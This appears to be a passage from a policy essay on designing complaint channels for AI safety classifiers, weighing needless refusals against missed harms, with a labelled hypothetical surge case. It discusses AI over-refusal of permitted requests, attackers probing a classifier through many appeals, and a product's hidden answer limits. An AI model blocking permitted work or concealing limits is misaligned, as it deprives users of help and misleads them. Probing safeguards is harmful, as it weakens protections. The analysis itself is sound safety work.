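The closest legal model for complaints about over-refusal is the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Online platforms must let people challenge the removal of their posts for free for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software. If someone frequently sends obviously unfounded complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a while. These duties apply to services that publish users' content, and small companies are mostly exempt. The duties probably don't cover a refusal in a private chat, but an AI company could adopt them voluntarily.

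### Taking in reports

A company should have one form for over-refusals and another for harm, with different staff reading each. Wei and Heim warn that complaints about a product can overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. If one team reads everything in order of arrival, 1,000 complaints about refused homework requests will delay a report from a hospital. But the same managers should see the results from both forms, because a change that satisfies one group may harm the other.

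People without an account must be able to use the harm form. The mother in Utah took her complaint to the Federal Trade Commission because she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI. Accepting reports from more groups can also add cases and details, as it has in aviation. The longer version of Wei and Heim's paper describes a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also submitted.

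A relative may have only a screenshot and a rough date. The company can use the user's email address to find the account, but it shouldn't tell the relative what the conversations contain, or even that the account exists, because the person writing could be a stalker or an abusive former partner. It should also have a written rule for when such a report justifies reading the conversations, such as when it describes an immediate danger to someone's life.

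Users should be able to open the over-refusal form from the blocked message. The company's software can then attach the request, the time, the model and classifier versions, and the classifier's score, so the user only has to say what they were trying to do and what they did instead. The second answer helps the company estimate C_r, the cost of a needless refusal. On the harm form, the company should ask what happened, when, who was hurt and whether the danger continues. Dai and colleagues point out that some harm develops over weeks, so people must be able to describe more than one conversation. Everything else should be optional, because people abandon long forms.

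### Deciding what to investigate

The company should group reports by account and then by request. If 500 people paste the same prompt from a viral post, staff have only one possible error to check.

Organized campaigns are harder to handle, because their members may be telling the truth. The company shouldn't discard their reports, but it can separate blocks from before the campaign from those after it began, since organizers may have asked people to trigger the later ones by pasting in a prompt. Organizers can also encourage people to dig up old blocks, so even the reports of earlier blocks aren't a random sample.

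The company could copy the European rule and respond to repeated unfounded complaints about refusals with a warning, then a temporary suspension. It shouldn't apply that rule to the form for reporting harm, because someone who has sent ten implausible reports may be ill, and the eleventh may describe a real emergency.

Staff should then rank reports by severity, not by how many people sent them. Anthropic's proposed scale for bypasses works this way, but it covers only misses. A similar scale for over-refusals could be based on how much the person lost, whether they had another way to get help, and whether the classifier blocks the request again when staff resend it. A report from a nurse who couldn't check a dose would rank above 1,000 reports from people who couldn't get a joke.

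Each week, the company should also put the same two questions to a random sample of blocked users who did not complain. Many won't reply, but the company has everyone's blocked requests, so it can check whether the people who replied had made different kinds of requests from those who didn't.

Finally, the company needs a written rule, adopted before any surge, for when staff must open an investigation. They might have to open one if any of these happens:

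- Someone credibly reports a death, a serious injury or a continuing danger.
- The classifier repeatedly blocks a harmless request that the company's policy allows.
- The number of complaining accounts per 1,000 blocks is more than twice its usual level, leaving out copied prompts.
- An audit or the random follow-up finds more errors than the company had planned for.

A manager who decides not to investigate should have to record why. Dai and colleagues list several possible triggers for an investigation, from a formal statistical test to a looser reading of clusters of reports. A formal test is harder for people inside the company to manipulate, but staff can only test for problems they have already thought of, so someone should also read a sample of reports without a hypothesis in mind.

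### Changing the safeguard

After an investigation, a company should change a safeguard only if it has measured both needless refusals and misses through a silent trial and adversarial testing. Before it sees the results, it should write down how many needless refusals it considers as bad as one miss (the ratio C_h/C_r).

It should then publish both error rates together, with their margins of error and the number of people who complained. The Digital Services Act is a partial precedent, because it requires companies that moderate content automatically to report indicators of their systems' accuracy. Dai and colleagues also suggest contacting the people who reported a problem. This would show them that reporting has some effect and let them tell the company if the fix doesn't work.

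### A surge of complaints

Suppose a post goes viral because it shows a model refusing to say whether two cleaning products are safe to use together. In a normal week, the company's chemistry classifier blocks 20,000 requests and 200 accounts complain. In the week after the post, it blocks 26,000 requests and the company receives 6,000 messages. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Of the 6,000 messages, 1,500 don't match any block, probably because the senders had only read the post. The other 4,500 come from 3,600 accounts. Of those accounts, 2,400 pasted in the prompt from the post and 1,200 complained about requests of their own, including 300 about blocks from before the post.

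Meanwhile, four reports arrive on the harm form. In one, a nurse says that a man inhaled chlorine after the model told him a mixture was safe. Different staff read this form, so her report doesn't wait behind 6,000 others, and they open an investigation the same day. Her report also gives the company a reason not to respond to the post by letting the model answer every question about cleaning products.

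Staff resend the prompt from the post, and the classifier blocks it every time. Allowing that one prompt would be the quickest way to end the protest, but it wouldn't help people who ask similar questions in other words.

To see whether the wider problem has grown, the company excludes the 5,000 blocks of the copied prompt and the 300 complaints about older blocks. That leaves 900 complaining accounts and 21,000 blocks, or 43 accounts per 1,000 blocks, compared with the usual 10. Under the rule, the company must therefore investigate the classifier too.

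Reviewers grade a random 1,000 of the 21,000 blocks and find that 620 of the requests were harmless, compared with 600 in the previous audit. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the classifier has become worse. The share of wrongly blocked people who complain, however, has risen about fourfold. But 150 of the 1,000 blocked requests were harmless questions about cleaning products, which suggests about 3,150 such blocks a week, and nobody complained about most of them.

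The company also invites 500 people who didn't complain when it blocked their questions about cleaning products. Of the 150 who reply, 135 found the answer elsewhere, 13 gave up, and two mixed the products anyway and felt ill. The company had assumed that these refusals were only a nuisance, so even two cases lead it to raise its estimate of C_r, which lowers the ratio C_h/C_r from 1,000 to 500. It records the reason before it tests a new classifier.

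In a one-week silent trial, the new classifier allows 3,000 harmless requests that the old one would have refused, but it also misses two harmful requests that the old one would have blocked. If one miss is as bad as 500 needless refusals, the two misses are as bad as 1,000, so the change looks worthwhile. But with only two misses observed, the true weekly average could be as high as seven, which would be as bad as 3,500 refusals. The company therefore continues the trial. After four weeks, the new classifier has prevented 12,000 needless refusals and added eight misses. Even at the top of the range, about 16 misses, the harm would equal 8,000 refusals, fewer than the 12,000 prevented.

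Because of the nurse's report, reviewers also check whether the model answers the newly allowed questions correctly. If it does, and expert testers can't get help with a chemical weapon by disguising the request as a question about cleaning, the company can switch. It then publishes the results, with a range for each: about 3,000 fewer harmless requests blocked each week and about two more misses.

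The 6,000 messages led to the investigation but did not affect the final calculation. If 60 people had complained and the audit had found the same errors, the company would have made the same decision. But the old ratio of 1,000 would have required a longer trial, so a company could still get the answer it wanted by choosing the ratio. Outsiders could object to that choice only if the company published the ratio.

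### Which steps have evidence behind them

Nobody seems to have tested the whole design, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Step | Evidence from other fields | Evidence for AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forms | Many industries run several systems for different purposes | Untested |
| Reports from non-users | Extra groups of reporters add cases and details in aviation | Relatives already complain to regulators, but nobody has tested a form for them |
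| Link to the logged event | Drug databases have no equivalent | Rating buttons already work this way |
| Removing duplicates | Routine in drug safety | Untested for complaints |
| Detecting campaigns | Researchers have found clusters from lawsuits, usually long afterward | Untested, especially against organizers who know the rules |
| Ranking by severity | Routine in drug safety | Proposed for bypasses, untested for over-refusals |
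| Follow-up of people who didn't complain | Surveys have found fraud victims who never complained | Untested |
| Written rule for investigations | Drug agencies use screening thresholds | Tested only on simulated or old reports from other fields |
| Testing both errors | Drug agencies check reports against health records | Companies have run silent trials but rarely publish both errors |
| Publishing both rates | Required in part for content moderation, with unclear effects | Untested |

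The least certain steps are those that depend on how people react. Removing duplicate complaints from old data is a technical problem, but users may change how they complain once they know how the company counts complaints.

### Who should run the channel?

A company that runs its own complaint channel has the logs, knows when it changed a classifier and can fix a mistake quickly. But it can also ignore the results or define the problem narrowly. Dai and colleagues compare this with two alternatives. A business customer, such as a hospital, can collect reports from its staff, change its own guidelines and put pressure on the supplier. An independent organization can use publicity or lawsuits, but it sees little beyond the reports and can't change the model.

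Independent projects also struggle to last. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's algorithm had recommended a disproportionate share of them and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. Another project, a browser extension called UberCheats, no longer exists. A government agency would have steadier funding, but Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad.

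NASA's reporting system for aviation, often cited as the model, is an imperfect fit for AI. Pilots who fear punishment for their own mistakes trust it because NASA is independent of the aviation regulator. Most people who complain about a chatbot have made no mistake and mainly want someone to fix the problem, which NASA's system isn't built to do. A neutral administrator would be more useful for employees of AI companies who know about a harm, or for users who would have to admit breaking the rules to report one.

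It therefore seems best to divide the work. The company would handle over-refusals, because it has the blocked requests and can correct the classifier. An independent body would receive a copy of every harm report and regularly check a random sample of the company's decisions on both kinds of complaint. Unless the law requires the company to cooperate, however, this arrangement could fail as it did with the railroads.

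### Who should decide where the line is?

Dai and colleagues make a democratic argument for public reporting. Citizens in a democracy vote, and they can also object to what their government does afterward. People affected by an AI system should likewise be able to object after its release, and the company should have to take their objections seriously.

The argument is a persuasive reason to listen, but it doesn't settle who should set the threshold. People who volunteer complaints don't represent the whole public, and votes on LMArena show that users may prefer an unsafe answer when someone else would bear the harm. Experts have blind spots too. Biologists can estimate how much an answer would help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to say how many students' questions it is worth blocking to prevent one such attempt.

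A company can use the threshold rule to divide the question into parts. Experts can estimate how likely harm is and describe what it would involve, and refused users can say what they lost. How much weight to give each is a value judgment, which the company could put to a randomly selected panel that includes people who don't use the product. For biological weapons, anyone could be a victim, so a government has a stronger claim to make that judgment than any company or group of users. Anthropic consulted outside experts when it rewrote its biology rules, which helps with estimating the harm but not with deciding how to weigh it against the losses from refusals.

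### How much should the company reveal?

If the company publishes its rule for opening investigations, organizers of complaint campaigns will know how many complaints they need. In this design, they gain little by reaching that number, because it triggers an audit of randomly chosen blocks and doesn't directly loosen the safeguard. They could still waste reviewers' time. The company might limit this by letting complaint counts trigger at most one audit of each classifier per month, while still investigating every credible report of serious harm.

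Appeals create a different risk, because an attacker could submit 100 versions of a dangerous request and use the replies to find out what the classifier allows. The company can tell people whether it confirmed a mistake without revealing which words caused the block or how close the score was to the threshold. It could also limit the number of appeals from each account, though attackers can open more accounts.

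Dai and colleagues suggest that visible summaries of complaints might encourage people with similar problems to report them. Someone who thought a refusal was their own fault might learn that it wasn't. But a running public total would also draw more reports about whatever complaint was already popular, so the company would do better to publish totals after an investigation closes.

At a minimum, the company has to tell people when it blocks or weakens an answer. No complaint form could have helped users affected by Fable 5's hidden limits.
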